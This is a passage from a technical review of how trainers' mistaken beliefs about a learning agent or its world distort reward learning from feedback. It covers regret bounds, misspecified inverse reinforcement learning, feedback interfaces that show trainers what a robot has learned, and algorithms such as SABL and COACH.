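Suppose a robot can press one of two buttons at every step, forever. Button A earns 0.18 each time and button B earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, always pressing A is worth 3.60, and pressing B once before going back to A is worth 3.42. A trainer who values A at 3.50 and B at 3.52 is off by 0.1 on each, but she prefers B. If the robot follows her preference, it always presses B and loses the full 3.60, which is more than the paper's limit of 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2.

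The gap between two actions can shift by the sum of their errors, so the limit should be twice the largest error divided by 1 − γ, or 4 here. The example uses the proof's assumptions, which don't restrict how the trainer's values can be wrong.

An appendix gives a more useful limit on the loss when the trainer misjudges one action in each of several situations. It weights each error by the share of discounted time the trained agent spends in that situation, then adds up the results. With γ = 0.95, an error of 0.5 in a situation that takes up 2% of that time can lower the agent's performance by at most 0.2, compared with 10 under the cruder limit. A trainer's mistakes about common situations therefore matter more than equally large mistakes about rare ones.

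### A simulated trainer misjudges the agent

Dandekar and colleagues also measured the damage in a simulation with a program as the trainer. The agent had to cross a 7 × 7 grid to a goal worth +200. Two cliff squares, worth −200 each, lay on the straight line between its start and the goal. The agent made random moves at a fixed rate, to represent a robot with faulty motors or some other limit that training can't remove.

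The simulated trainer computed the best policy for an agent that makes random moves at the rate the trainer assumed. It then used the third formula to label pairs drawn from 100 random walks. The table shows the average return of the trained agents over 20 repetitions, with 95% margins of at most 0.32. The returns are small partly because the discount rate was 0.7, which reduces a reward of 200 on the eighth move to about 16.

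| Random moves the trainer assumed | Agent with none | Agent with 10% | Agent with 30% | Agent with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A faultless agent's return fell from 7.92 to 3.49 when the trainer assumed that 10% of its moves were random. Very erratic agents did worse when the trainer thought they were steadier than they were, because the trainer's labels taught them to walk close to the cliffs and they often fell off.

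An accurate belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent with 10% random moves, which did better when the trainer assumed it was faultless (3.11) than when the trainer correctly assumed 10% (1.47). Larger mistakes didn't always do more damage. For the faultless agent, assuming 50% random moves was no worse than assuming 10%. Assuming 10% also gave a worse result than assuming none in every column, even when 10% was closer to the truth.

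The learning method may explain part of this. The agents learned by contrastive preference learning, which turns labels directly into a policy. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), this method was derived from the regret formula, which assumes a faultless agent, so it may learn best from the labels of a trainer who makes the same assumption. If so, the best belief for a trainer to hold depends on the algorithm as well as on the agent's ability.

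The agent's handicap affected its returns more than the trainer's beliefs about it did. Even when the trainer's beliefs were accurate, returns dropped from 7.92 for the faultless agent to −7.36 for the most erratic one. The simulation used one map and one kind of handicap, so its figures don't predict how much a real trainer's mistake would lower returns.

### When the algorithm has the wrong model of the trainer

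A trainer's false belief does further damage if the algorithm doesn't account for it, because the algorithm's model of how the trainer chooses is then wrong. For example, if a trainer chooses long routes out of a mistaken fear of slipping, the algorithm may infer that the trainer likes long routes.

Most of the theory about such errors concerns demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a person's reward from what they do, needs an assumption about how people act on their rewards. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions the common methods can tolerate. A method that assumes perfect choices tolerates none. If the method instead assumes noisy choices, using the exponential rule from the maze experiments, it still finds a reward whose best policies are correct as long as the person picks the best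 action more often than any other.

None of the standard methods is guaranteed to work if the designer is wrong about the person's discount rate or the dynamics of the world. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that an arbitrarily small mistake about either can lead to a reward that has almost nothing to do with the true one. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had required the inferred reward to have exactly the same best policies as the true one, and had presumed that a small mistake would lead to a similar reward.

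The four squares show how this can happen. Suppose a person discounts at 0.94 but the algorithm assumes 0.95. The best routes are the same at both rates, so the demonstrations don't expose the mistake. Suppose also that a second reward matches the true one, except that it adds 950 for entering the bare square and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a rate of 0.95 these changes cancel, since 0.95 × 1,000 = 950, so the algorithm can't distinguish the second reward from the true one and might settle on either. But at the real rate of 0.94, the discounted penalty for leaving is only 940, so every visit to the bare square earns 10 points. A robot that plans with the second reward at this rate will keep going in and out of the square instead of taking the exit, which is worth only 1.

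A mistake about slipping can do the same. Suppose the algorithm uses a 10% chance of slipping on a step. It can't rule out a reward that adds 900 points for slipping and subtracts 100 for staying upright, because the two average out to zero. If the true chance is 11%, every such step gains 10 points on average.

These are worst cases. An algorithm that favours small or simple rewards would probably not choose one with such large numbers. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, but the designer would then have to be sure the true reward is among those left.

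### How bad is it usually?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also proved that a tiny error in the model of the person can ruin the inferred reward, but their proof assumes a person who behaves oddly at exactly the actions in the data. They showed that if a person's choices respond smoothly enough to changes in the reward, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

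In most of the experiments, the demonstrators were simulated. Some underestimated how often their moves would have unintended results, some gave too much weight to immediate rewards, and some were still learning the task. In each case, a small error in the model led to a small error in the reward.

The researchers also collected data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the algorithm a range of models of the player, from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The closer the model was to the real players, the more accurately the algorithm inferred the reward.

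Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error as the distance between the numbers that define two rewards. Two rewards can be close by this measure and still rank all policies in opposite order if both are small enough. Skalse and Abate also point out that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and don't say when their smoothness condition holds.

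The two sets of results are compatible. In the grid and Lunar Lander experiments, the algorithm had to find a single number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad, so it couldn't have arrived at a reward for going in and out of a square. These experiments are good evidence that reward learning degrades gently when the designer already knows nearly everything about the task, but much weaker evidence about a learner that has to work out a whole reward from scratch.

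The guarantee is also weak in practice. When a person has false beliefs about the dynamics, Hong and colleagues bound the resulting error in the model at 2|A|R/(1 − γ)² times the error in those beliefs, where |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and γ = 0.95, the multiplier is 3,200.

Designers may not need a perfect model of the person. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), treating a biased person as just noisy made the inferred reward far worse. But in many cases, knowing the type of bias was enough, even when the estimate of its strength was wrong. When the person was short-sighted, assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness still worked better than assuming none.

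### Demonstrations from a different world

In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied a learner whose world works differently from the demonstrator's. They proved that the mismatch lowers the learner's performance by at most γR/(1 − γ)² times the distance between the two sets of dynamics. With γ = 0.95 and R = 1, the multiplier is 380.

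Their three-state example shows where the loss comes from. The expert always tries to reach a good state, worth +1 at every step from then on, but 5% of the time ends up in a bad one, worth −1 at every step. The learner's world has no such accidents, but the learner copies how often the expert was in each state, so it deliberately goes to the bad state 5% of the time. It loses 1.9 points out of a possible 19. The general upper limit on the loss for the same mismatch is 38, the full difference between always reaching the good state and always reaching the bad one.

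The standard method also did steadily worse in grid worlds as the mismatch grew, again with simulated experts. But those experts understood their own world, whereas Elfie's planners misunderstood the only world they had, so the figures apply to the planners only by analogy.

### Results from 2026

Newer work has mostly added guarantees under narrower assumptions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a reward learned from a slightly mistaken expert transfers to new settings about as well as the expert would. The expert's own loss grows with the square of the mistake. But the proof assumes that a reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every setting. Someone who misunderstands the dynamics may violate this assumption, because their detours can look like a preference for something quite different.

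*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies learning a reward from preference labels when the learner's model of the world is inexact and it can't see everything. The error in the inferred reward then comes partly from the limited number of labels and partly from the learner's false picture of its situation. More labels reduce the first part of the error but don't by themselves correct the learner's picture.

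*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves limits on an agent's regret that depend on how far the labels deviate from the ideal, totaled over all of training. It also proves that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. A trainer's false belief would keep adding to that total for as long as the trainer held it.

A trainer who is still learning poses a different problem, because their behaviour changes as they improve. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if an observer knows only that a person's average performance will approach the best possible, they can infer the person's favourite action in each situation but not how the person ranks the others. To recover the whole reward, the observer needs a stronger assumption about how the person learns, for instance that their choices come to follow the noisy exponential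 rule.

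## Can trainers be given a better picture of the learner?

If trainers' false beliefs about a learner spoil their feedback, one remedy is to correct those beliefs. Researchers have shown trainers what a robot predicts they will do next, how it performs on test cases, whether a lesson had the effect they intended, and how it works internally. Some of these remedies improved trainers' teaching but not their understanding of the learner, so it matters which of the two a study measured.

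### Signalling the robot's current guess

A trainer who gives demonstrations learns little about the robot's progress, because the trainer does the task while the robot watches. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), the robot indicated during each demonstration what it expected the trainer to do.

The task was to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin that matched their shape. When the trainer picked an object, the learner moved towards the bin it rated most likely, more slowly if it was less certain. The learner kept a probability for each of 1,024 possible sorting rules and updated these probabilities after every demonstration, using the same kind of Bayesian calculation that Baker and colleagues used for inferring goals.

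Suppose the learner starts out strongly favouring the nearest bin for every object. Demonstrations with inner-ring objects are then wasted, because the learner would get those right anyway. A trainer who sees it head for the wrong bin whenever she picks an outer-ring object can concentrate on outer-ring objects.

In an online experiment, 87 people taught a virtual learner, first without signals and then with them. Some taught a learner that had no initial preference between the rules. Others taught one with the misleading preference for the nearest bin, or one that had no information about shape and so could never learn the outer-ring rule. Afterwards they rated how well the learner had learned each rule. Huang and colleagues converted each rating to a number from 0 to 1 and calculated

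error = trainer's estimate − average probability the learner gives to the correct bin

A positive error means the trainer overestimated the learner, and a negative one means she underestimated it. For example, if her rating comes to 0.9 and the learner gives the correct bin an average probability of 0.4, the error is +0.5.

| Learner | Effect of signals on trainers' estimates | Effect on the learner's final performance |
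|---|---|---|
| No initial preference | More accurate for both rules | No difference |
| Misleading preference for the nearest bin | No significant change | Better |
| No information about shape | More accurate for the outer-ring rule | Worse |

The signals made trainers more confident in the learner that had no initial preference, although it learned no better, so trainers had been underestimating it. They had been overestimating the learner that lacked information about shape. For the learner with the misleading preference, the signals didn't clearly improve trainers' estimates, but they led trainers to teach better by demonstrating more outer-ring objects, and the learner performed better.

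The learner that couldn't detect shape got more demonstrations when it gave signals, because trainers kept trying to teach it the outer-ring rule until they realised this was impossible. Its performance dropped, perhaps because it fitted the extra examples using only the features it could detect. Huang and colleagues argue that when a robot can't learn a task, the trainer finding this out matters more than the drop in performance.

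The error measure isn't perfect, because it subtracts a probability from the trainer's rating of whether the learner knows a rule. A learner that assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct bin and 0.2 to each of the others will choose correctly every time, but a trainer who gives it the highest rating would still have an error of +0.4.

Huang and colleagues then tried a subtler signal with a PR2, a large two-armed robot, which turned its head towards the bin it expected the object to go into. Seventeen students taught it, again first without the signal and then with it. The robot started with the misleading preference, and nobody told the students what its gaze meant. Nine students worked out that the gaze had to do with the sorting rule. The others thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from, or nodding.

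The nine who understood the gaze judged the inner-ring rule more accurately, demonstrated more outer-ring objects and taught the robot better than they had without it. The other eight did not improve on any of these measures, but they also said that the gaze made it easier to tell what the robot knew and when to stop teaching. A signal can therefore make trainers feel better informed even when they misread it. Practice alone is less likely to explain the improvement in the nine, because the eight had practised just as much, but both groups were very small.

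Having the learner move more slowly to show uncertainty didn't help. Online trainers taught no better when the learner's speed varied than when it was fixed, and hardly anyone noticed the changes in how fast the PR2 robot turned its head.

### Testing what the robot has learned

This kind of signal covers only the object in the trainer's hand. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) compared ways of showing how well a robot would handle situations that nobody had demonstrated.

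In their first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics guided a small robot arm through a flat maze by hand. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone, which the researchers represented by 140 points. Each person taught it with no feedback, with a picture, and with the picture plus some rules about where to demonstrate next. The picture appeared after each demonstration and showed the path the robot would now take from every point, in green if it would succeed and in red if it would fail. Sena and Howard measured

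teaching efficiency = share of the task the robot can do / number of demonstrations

For example, a trainer whose robot succeeds from 94% of the points after seven demonstrations has an efficiency of 13.4%. Median efficiency was 7.6% without feedback, 13.4% with the picture, and 14.0% with the picture and rules. The picture therefore raised the median by about 76%. The paper describes this as an improvement of about 180%, but that is the ratio of 13.4% to 7.6%, not the increase.

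Trainers without feedback tended to give too few demonstrations, and only seven of the 30 taught the robot reasonably well. Trainers who saw a picture of where the robot still failed all got it to cover nearly the whole starting zone, without needing a lesson on the learning algorithm.

A picture like this is harder to make for a complicated task. In the second experiment, 36 workers at a horticultural site taught a full-sized robot arm to take plants out of a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin. The arm needed about 25 seconds per plant, so testing every position would have taken about 40 minutes. The workers were split into four groups of nine, and each taught the robot from scratch in three sessions of up to 15 minutes.

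The first group saw no attempts by the robot until they had finished a session. The second saw it repeat each demonstration straight afterwards. The third could ask it to try any plant. The fourth saw it try the same five plants after every demonstration, one in each corner of the tray and one in the centre. The last column of the table shows the reported totals divided by the 27 sessions in each group.

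| What trainers saw while teaching | Average efficiency | Demonstrations that added little or nothing | Plants the robot still couldn't pick, per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 12.8% | 54 | 18 |
| A repeat of the last demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 23 |
| Tests the trainer chose | 15.3% | 39 | 18 |
| Five fixed tests | 23.5% | 6 | 31 |

Sena and Howard conclude that feedback helps if it shows how well the robot generalises, and that novices don't know how to test this for themselves. The fixed tests led to much more efficient teaching than any other condition, but the robots in that group ended up able to pick fewer plants than those in the other groups.

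Judging by the averages, trainers with the fixed tests gave about three demonstrations per session, while those who saw no attempts gave about six. Early demonstrations usually teach a robot the most, so stopping early tends to raise efficiency, which may explain some of the fixed tests' advantage. Sena and Howard suggest that trainers with the fixed tests either thought they had finished or ran out of time, since the five tests took about two minutes after every demonstration. The maze is better evidence that test results improve what a robot finally learns, because there the picture improved coverage as well as efficiency.

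Repeating the last demonstration may instead help trainers avoid mistakes. Nobody in that group demonstrated the wrong plant by accident, while each of the other groups did so three or four times. The numbers are tiny, but a trainer who sees her mistake played back has a good chance of noticing it.

### Comparing what the trainer meant with what the robot learned

A robot may pass a test because it learned something the trainer didn't mean to teach. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, by Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, describes a score for detecting this during teaching.

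Their 150 participants taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle similar to sudoku, with tokens that differed in shape, colour and size. In each of up to 25 rounds, they showed it three tokens and typed what they wanted to teach in at most ten words. The robot saw only the tokens. Three blue tokens taught it the concept "blue", and three different shapes taught it that shapes must differ. A language model matched the typed intention to the concepts the robot could learn, and the program calculated

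mismatch = 1 − (number of concepts both intended and learned) / (number of concepts learned)

If the robot learned nothing, the mismatch was 1. Suppose a trainer types "different shapes" and shows a small blue circle, a small red square and a large yellow triangle. The robot learns that shapes must differ, but also that colours must differ, so the mismatch is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

The formula leaves out anything the trainer intended but failed to teach. In one of the paper's examples, someone wants to teach a robot two rules, different shapes and different colours, but the robot learns only the rule about colours. The paper gives this a score of 0.5, but the printed formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, a perfect match. The score also doesn't distinguish a false belief about the robot from a slip of the hand, because either can produce a lesson the trainer didn't intend.

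One group of 50 received feedback based on the average mismatch so far. Another 50 were told only whether the robot had learned anything in the last round. The remaining 50 received neither kind of feedback. All three groups saw the robot attempt the puzzle after every fifth round. The table gives the average teaching scores and answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

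| | Intention-based feedback | Performance feedback | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching score, out of 13 | 10.52 | 9.54 | 8.88 |
| "I have a correct mental model" of how the robot learns | 2.06 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| The feedback was helpful | 1.94 | 2.28 | 2.02 |
| Teaching the robot was frustrating | 4.56 | 4.28 | 4.48 |

Intention-based feedback clearly beat providing neither intention-based nor performance feedback (p = 0.003), but its advantage over performance feedback is much less certain. That comparison just reached significance on a one-sided test, which can only detect a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10.

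Richter and colleagues had also predicted that trainers would understand the robot better, and they cite the faster teaching as support. But the trainers didn't report any better understanding, and those with intention-based feedback found it the least helpful. The paper suggests another reason they taught faster. Someone who wants to teach "large" but shows three small tokens gets positive performance feedback, because the robot has learned something. Intention-based feedback doesn't encourage the mistake, so it can steer people away from a bad strategy even if they never work out why it was bad.

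Self-ratings are weak evidence of whether people understood the robot, because people who are repeatedly told that their lessons didn't work may lose confidence even as their understanding improves. A more direct test would have been to show everyone three new tokens at the end and ask what the robot would learn from them.

### Explaining how the machine works

Another approach is to explain the learner itself. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken a course in AI. The participants watched a trained program play a simple war game and predicted which object it would attack at each of 14 decisions.

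After each decision, some participants saw bars that split the program's predicted future score into six sources, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. Others saw heat maps showing which objects had most affected the predictions. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the program made its decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions against a list of facts about the program.

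People who saw both explanations described the program significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). People who saw only one did not differ significantly from those who saw neither. But the bars were tiring to use, and at three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and those with none made the best. At one of these decisions, someone without explanations correctly reasoned that the program would attack the weakest enemy, while someone with both tried to rank several factors and got it wrong. No group clearly became better at predicting over the session.

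The bars did help a few people notice a quirk left over from training. The program had explored by making random moves, which sometimes hit its own side. After the random moves stopped, its estimates still included losses from these accidents. Only eight participants showed signs of understanding this, and all eight had seen the bars. A trainer who missed it might mistake the program's overestimate of the risk of hitting its own side for good judgement. But these participants watched a program that had already been trained, so the study doesn't show whether either explanation would have improved anyone's feedback.

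Explanations can also cover a robot's parts and their limits. In *Why robots should be technical*, Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020) used a robot that learns the names of objects. It recognises an object only by a black marker stuck to it, it needs exact phrases, and it follows a fixed order of steps. If a person says "It is a cup" instead of "This is a cup", the robot breaks off the lesson, though a child would have understood.

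The researchers made an instruction video about these features and avoided wording that compared the robot to a person. For example, the video described the microphone as processing speech input, not as hearing. They also made a live display of what the robot's camera had detected, which words the robot had recognised and which step it had reached. The 122 people in the analysis watched recordings of the robot with the video, the display, both or neither, and then listed the robot's components and abilities.

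People who had both the video and the display named more of the relevant hardware than people who had neither (p = 0.021). The groups didn't differ significantly in how many of the robot's abilities they listed. Much of the difference in hardware named came from the microphone, which people who had seen the video mentioned far more often, perhaps only because they remembered the video pointing it out. To teach the robot well, they would also have to know how its limits affect what they need to do, such as turning the marker towards the camera.

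This kind of instruction is more specific than the general lecture after which students saw more intention in robots, so that result is no reason to expect this instruction to fail. The greater risk may be overload, as with the bars and heat maps. *What you need to know about a learning robot* (2023) proposes explaining only the parts of the robot that a user misunderstands or doesn't know about, because users won't spend long on training. A designer would first have to find out what each user believes, which is the purpose of the mismatch score.

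### Showing the agent's real behaviour

Trainers could also learn what an agent can do by watching it. Dandekar and colleagues recommend this to people who collect preference labels. Developers could tell labellers about known limits, such as a car that can't turn sharply, though labellers may lack the expertise to use such facts. Alternatively, developers could collect labels in batches, train the agent on each batch, and show labellers its latest behaviour before collecting the next. This would also let labellers see how their earlier labels had changed the agent's behaviour.

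But if a single video can shift people's labels, developers can also use videos to steer those labels. A company that wanted approval for fast driving could show only the trips that went well. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish honest calibration from manipulation by whether the examples represent how the agent really behaves. They advise developers to sample clips from the agent's current behaviour without filtering out the failures.

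A small random sample can still mislead. If a car crashes on one drive in ten, there is a 59% chance that five random clips will contain no crash. A developer would need 29 clips for a 95% chance of including at least one. Few labellers would watch that many, so it might be better to show a few clips and state the crash rate.

Examples can also be selected honestly. Sena and Howard chose the plants at the corners and centre of the tray because five plants chosen at random might all have been close together. A developer might likewise show clips of the junctions that are hardest for a car. Such clips mislead a labeller who takes them for ordinary driving, but not one who knows how the developer chose them.

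Showing labellers the agent's current behaviour can also lead to wrong labels, because a label should suit the agent as it will be after training, when it may have improved. In the task with the safe and risky actions, a labeller who correctly sees that the agent now wins only 40% of the time at the second choice will prefer the safe action. That is the wrong label if the agent will eventually win 60%. Labellers therefore also need to know how much the agent is likely to improve, which a video of its current behaviour can't show.

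### When caution hides the evidence

Regular updates correct overconfidence better than they correct unjustified fear. Suppose the agent already wins 60% of the time after the risky action, and the trainer watches ten random attempts. The agent has about a one in six chance of winning four or fewer. If it does, she may reasonably conclude that the risk isn't worth taking and label the safe action as better. The agent then learns to choose the safe action, which ends the task at once, so it never reaches the second choice again. Every later video shows it playing safe and earning nothing, as she expected, so she sees no evidence that her fear was unjustified.

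Now suppose the agent wins only 40% of the time. The trainer has the same one in six chance of seeing six or more wins in ten attempts and concluding that the risk is worth taking. But her labels then lead the agent to keep taking the second choice, so she sees more losses until she changes her mind.

The videos are accurate and representative in both cases, but the frightened trainer's own feedback has stopped the agent from entering the informative situations. Shaheen and colleagues had the same worry about people who plan routes like Elfie's. Occasional exploration would produce some evidence, but a trainer who sees a random step towards the edge may well punish it before anything else happens.

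A designer can avoid this problem by testing the agent in the situation the trainer is afraid of. In the task with the risky action, the designer would start the agent at the second choice. If it had won four of its first ten attempts, 20 more would produce about 12 more wins. The trainer would then have seen about 16 wins in 30 attempts, enough to make the risk look worthwhile. In Sena and Howard's fixed tests, the robot similarly had to try the corners of the tray whether or not the trainer had thought of them.

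Such tests are easy to run in simulation if the fear is about the agent's skill. A simulation can't show whether a real floor is slippery, because its designer had to choose how slippery to make the simulated floor. Testing that would require putting the robot on the real floor, preferably with a safety rope.

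## Can a learning algorithm allow for a trainer's false beliefs?

A designer can change how the learner interprets trainers' feedback instead of correcting their beliefs. The learner might infer what a trainer's silence means, treat her feedback as a comment on its current behaviour, or estimate how she thinks the world works.

### What does silence mean?

Some dog trainers give a biscuit for every success and ignore mistakes, expecting the dog to take a missing biscuit as a bad sign. Others scold mistakes and say nothing when the dog gets it right, so their silence means approval. A program that ignores silence, as the action-signalling learner does, can't learn from either kind.

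Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, wrote a program called SABL that takes the trainer's habits into account. It assumes that she judges each action correct or wrong, and misjudges it with probability ε. If she judges it correct, she stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise rewards it. If she judges it wrong, she stays silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise punishes it. This gives

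P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Like the action-signalling learner, the program uses Bayes' rule after each response to update the probability that each action is the correct one in that situation.

In their task, a dog in the middle of the screen had to run towards whichever of the four edges a rat was coming from. Suppose the dog runs left for the first time and the trainer says nothing. Each direction starts with a probability of 25%, and ε is 0.05.

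| Trainer's habit | μ₊ | μ₋ | Silence if left is correct | Silence if left is wrong | Chance that left is correct, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and punishes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 5% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 67% |

A reward, by contrast, multiplies the odds that left is correct by 19 whatever the trainer's habits.

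SABL must be given the trainer's habits in advance. A second version, I-SABL, infers them from situations where it has already identified the correct action with fair confidence. Suppose it assigns equal probability to the three habits in the table and has already learned that left is correct in one situation. The trainer rewards it for going left and says nothing when it goes up by mistake. The probability that she mostly rewards rises from a third to 88%. In a new situation, her silence after an action then lowers the odds that the action is correct by a factor of about five.

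In its general form, I-SABL allows any combination of μ₊ and μ₋, and chooses the action with the highest score in each situation:

score = c₁ × (rewards − punishments) + c₂ × silences

The algorithm re-estimates c₁ and c₂ from the feedback so far and repeats the calculation until its choices stop changing. c₂ is positive for a trainer who mostly punishes and negative for one who mostly rewards. In the second case, with the numbers in the table, two silences would outweigh a reward.

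Loftin and colleagues tested the programs on volunteers, many of whom had experience training dogs. The volunteers mostly rewarded in 125 of 227 sessions, both rewarded and punished in 93, and mostly punished in 6. In one study, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of its sessions, compared with 23% for a version of SABL that assumed trainers both reward and punish. But only 26 people in that study finished training at least one dog, and nearly all the participants had trained dogs before. Paid online workers both rewarded and punished in 446 of 519 sessions, so there was less silence to interpret and I-SABL would probably help less.

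In an earlier study, Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two programs that treat feedback as a number to average. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, while the other two did so in 17% and 19%. But this version of SABL ignored silence, so its advantage must have come from something other than interpreting silence.

Making a wrong assumption about a trainer's silence can be worse than ignoring the silence. With simulated trainers who mostly rewarded, I-SABL identified the right task after an average of 69 steps, while a version that ignored silence took 153. A version that assumed the trainers mostly punished usually failed to identify the task at all, because it treated their silence after each mistake as approval.

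I-SABL also assumes that a trainer's habits stay the same. One participant rewarded every correct response at first, then only some once the dog had improved. A program that had learned her early habits would count her later silences against the correct action. In about 85% of sessions in the first volunteer study, people kept the same habit from start to finish, but the sessions were short.

### Why fading praise can still teach

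COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues based on policy-dependent feedback, copes better with praise that fades. It treats feedback f as an estimate of the advantage of action a in state s, and changes the numbers θ that control the policy π by

Δθ = η f × ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

The gradient ∇π is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely, and η sets the size of the step. Dividing by π(a | s) corrects for the robot taking some actions more often than others. Positive feedback makes an action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing.

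On the four squares, going left to the dirt is worth 1.36 and going right to the exit is worth 0.95. The table shows the feedback from a trainer who judges advantages perfectly.

| The robot's first move | Average value | Feedback for left | Feedback for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, left 10% | 0.99 | +0.37 | −0.04 |
| Right 10% of the time, left 90% | 1.32 | +0.04 | −0.37 |

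As the robot learns to go left, the trainer's praise for it shrinks to almost nothing. A program that treats praise as a fixed reward would lower its estimate of that action's value, but COACH keeps adjusting the robot's behavior toward going left, by smaller amounts.

TAMER, which stores a fixed reward, can go wrong even while the trainer is still praising the robot. Suppose a burst of button presses has trained it to predict a reward of 5 for staying put, and it predicts 4 for driving forward. The robot stays put, and the trainer presses the button once to approve. If TAMER averages this +1 with its prediction of 5, the new prediction is 3, which is below the 4 for driving forward, so the robot drives off. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure repeatedly on a real robot.

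For COACH to work as intended, the trainer has to know how the robot currently behaves, which she can only guess by watching it. But the algorithm can allow for one kind of mistake. If she overestimates the robot's average performance in a given state, her feedback for every action in that state is too low by the same amount. Because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, the effects of this error cancel out on average.

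For example, suppose she overestimates the average by 0.5 in the first row of the table. Her feedback is then −0.13 for left and −0.54 for right. She punishes both moves, but the robot still shifts towards left, because she punishes left less. This works only if she can vary the size of her punishments. If her only button sends −1, both moves get the same feedback and the robot learns nothing from it on average.

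COACH can't correct a trainer's mistaken beliefs about the actions themselves. If she thinks the floor near the dirt is slippery, she will undervalue going left, and the difference between the values she gives the two moves will be wrong.

A single trainer, one of the researchers, tested COACH on a physical robot and deliberately let praise fade. The robot, a TurtleBot with a camera, chose an action every 33 milliseconds. With COACH, it learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three simplest. But the trainer had a +4 button that let COACH credit a much longer stretch of past behaviour, which TAMER couldn't do. That may explain why TAMER failed at the two harder behaviours.

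*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learn from raw images in the game Minecraft. Shah, Halpern and colleagues found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that the original COACH can perform suboptimally with three kinds of feedback, including advantages. They proved that a variant, E-COACH, converges with all three.

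### Inferring what the trainer believes

A program can correct for a trainer's false belief about the world if it can work out what she believes. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* does this by having people perform tasks with known goals. It uses the exponential choice rule from the maze experiments and calculates the action values as

Q(s, a) = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, V(s′) is its value to the person, and the expectation uses the dynamics the person believes in. The program is given the reward R, so it searches for the dynamics that make the person's choices most probable. It can then keep those dynamics fixed to infer what the person wants in a new task.

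The program needs data from several tasks. If someone only ever tries to reach one target, everything she does is consistent with her believing that all actions lead straight there. A second target rules this out, because the same action can't lead straight to both. The designer can also restrict the search to beliefs close to the real dynamics.

Twelve people played Lunar Lander, trying to land at nine different sites. They played as though the game ran more slowly than it did, but they may have understood the physics and reacted too slowly. When the program translated their commands, they agreed more strongly that the game carried out their intended actions, with ratings rising from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The assistance also cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which could have made landing easier whatever the players believed. The researchers used only simulations to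 test whether the method recovers people's rewards. In those simulations it succeeded where a standard method failed.

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, tried to infer wishes and beliefs together from people's ratings of a robot. Their program assumes that people rate behaviour by how closely it matches what they expected:

expected rating = highest rating × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

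Here pᵢ is the probability that the person would have expected the robot's i-th action, given what she wants and how she thinks the robot works. If the highest rating is 5 and the robot takes two actions, with p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.4, her expected rating is 5 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 3.

The program starts with a range of wishes and beliefs the trainer might have. At each update it draws samples, predicts the ratings each would produce, and shifts the range towards the samples whose predictions closely matched the actual ratings. Prior assumptions limit how far the range moves. In a simulation where the trainer had the robot's "up" and "down" commands the wrong way round, the program recovered the pattern of her preferences. Two methods that ignored her mistake inferred roughly the opposite.

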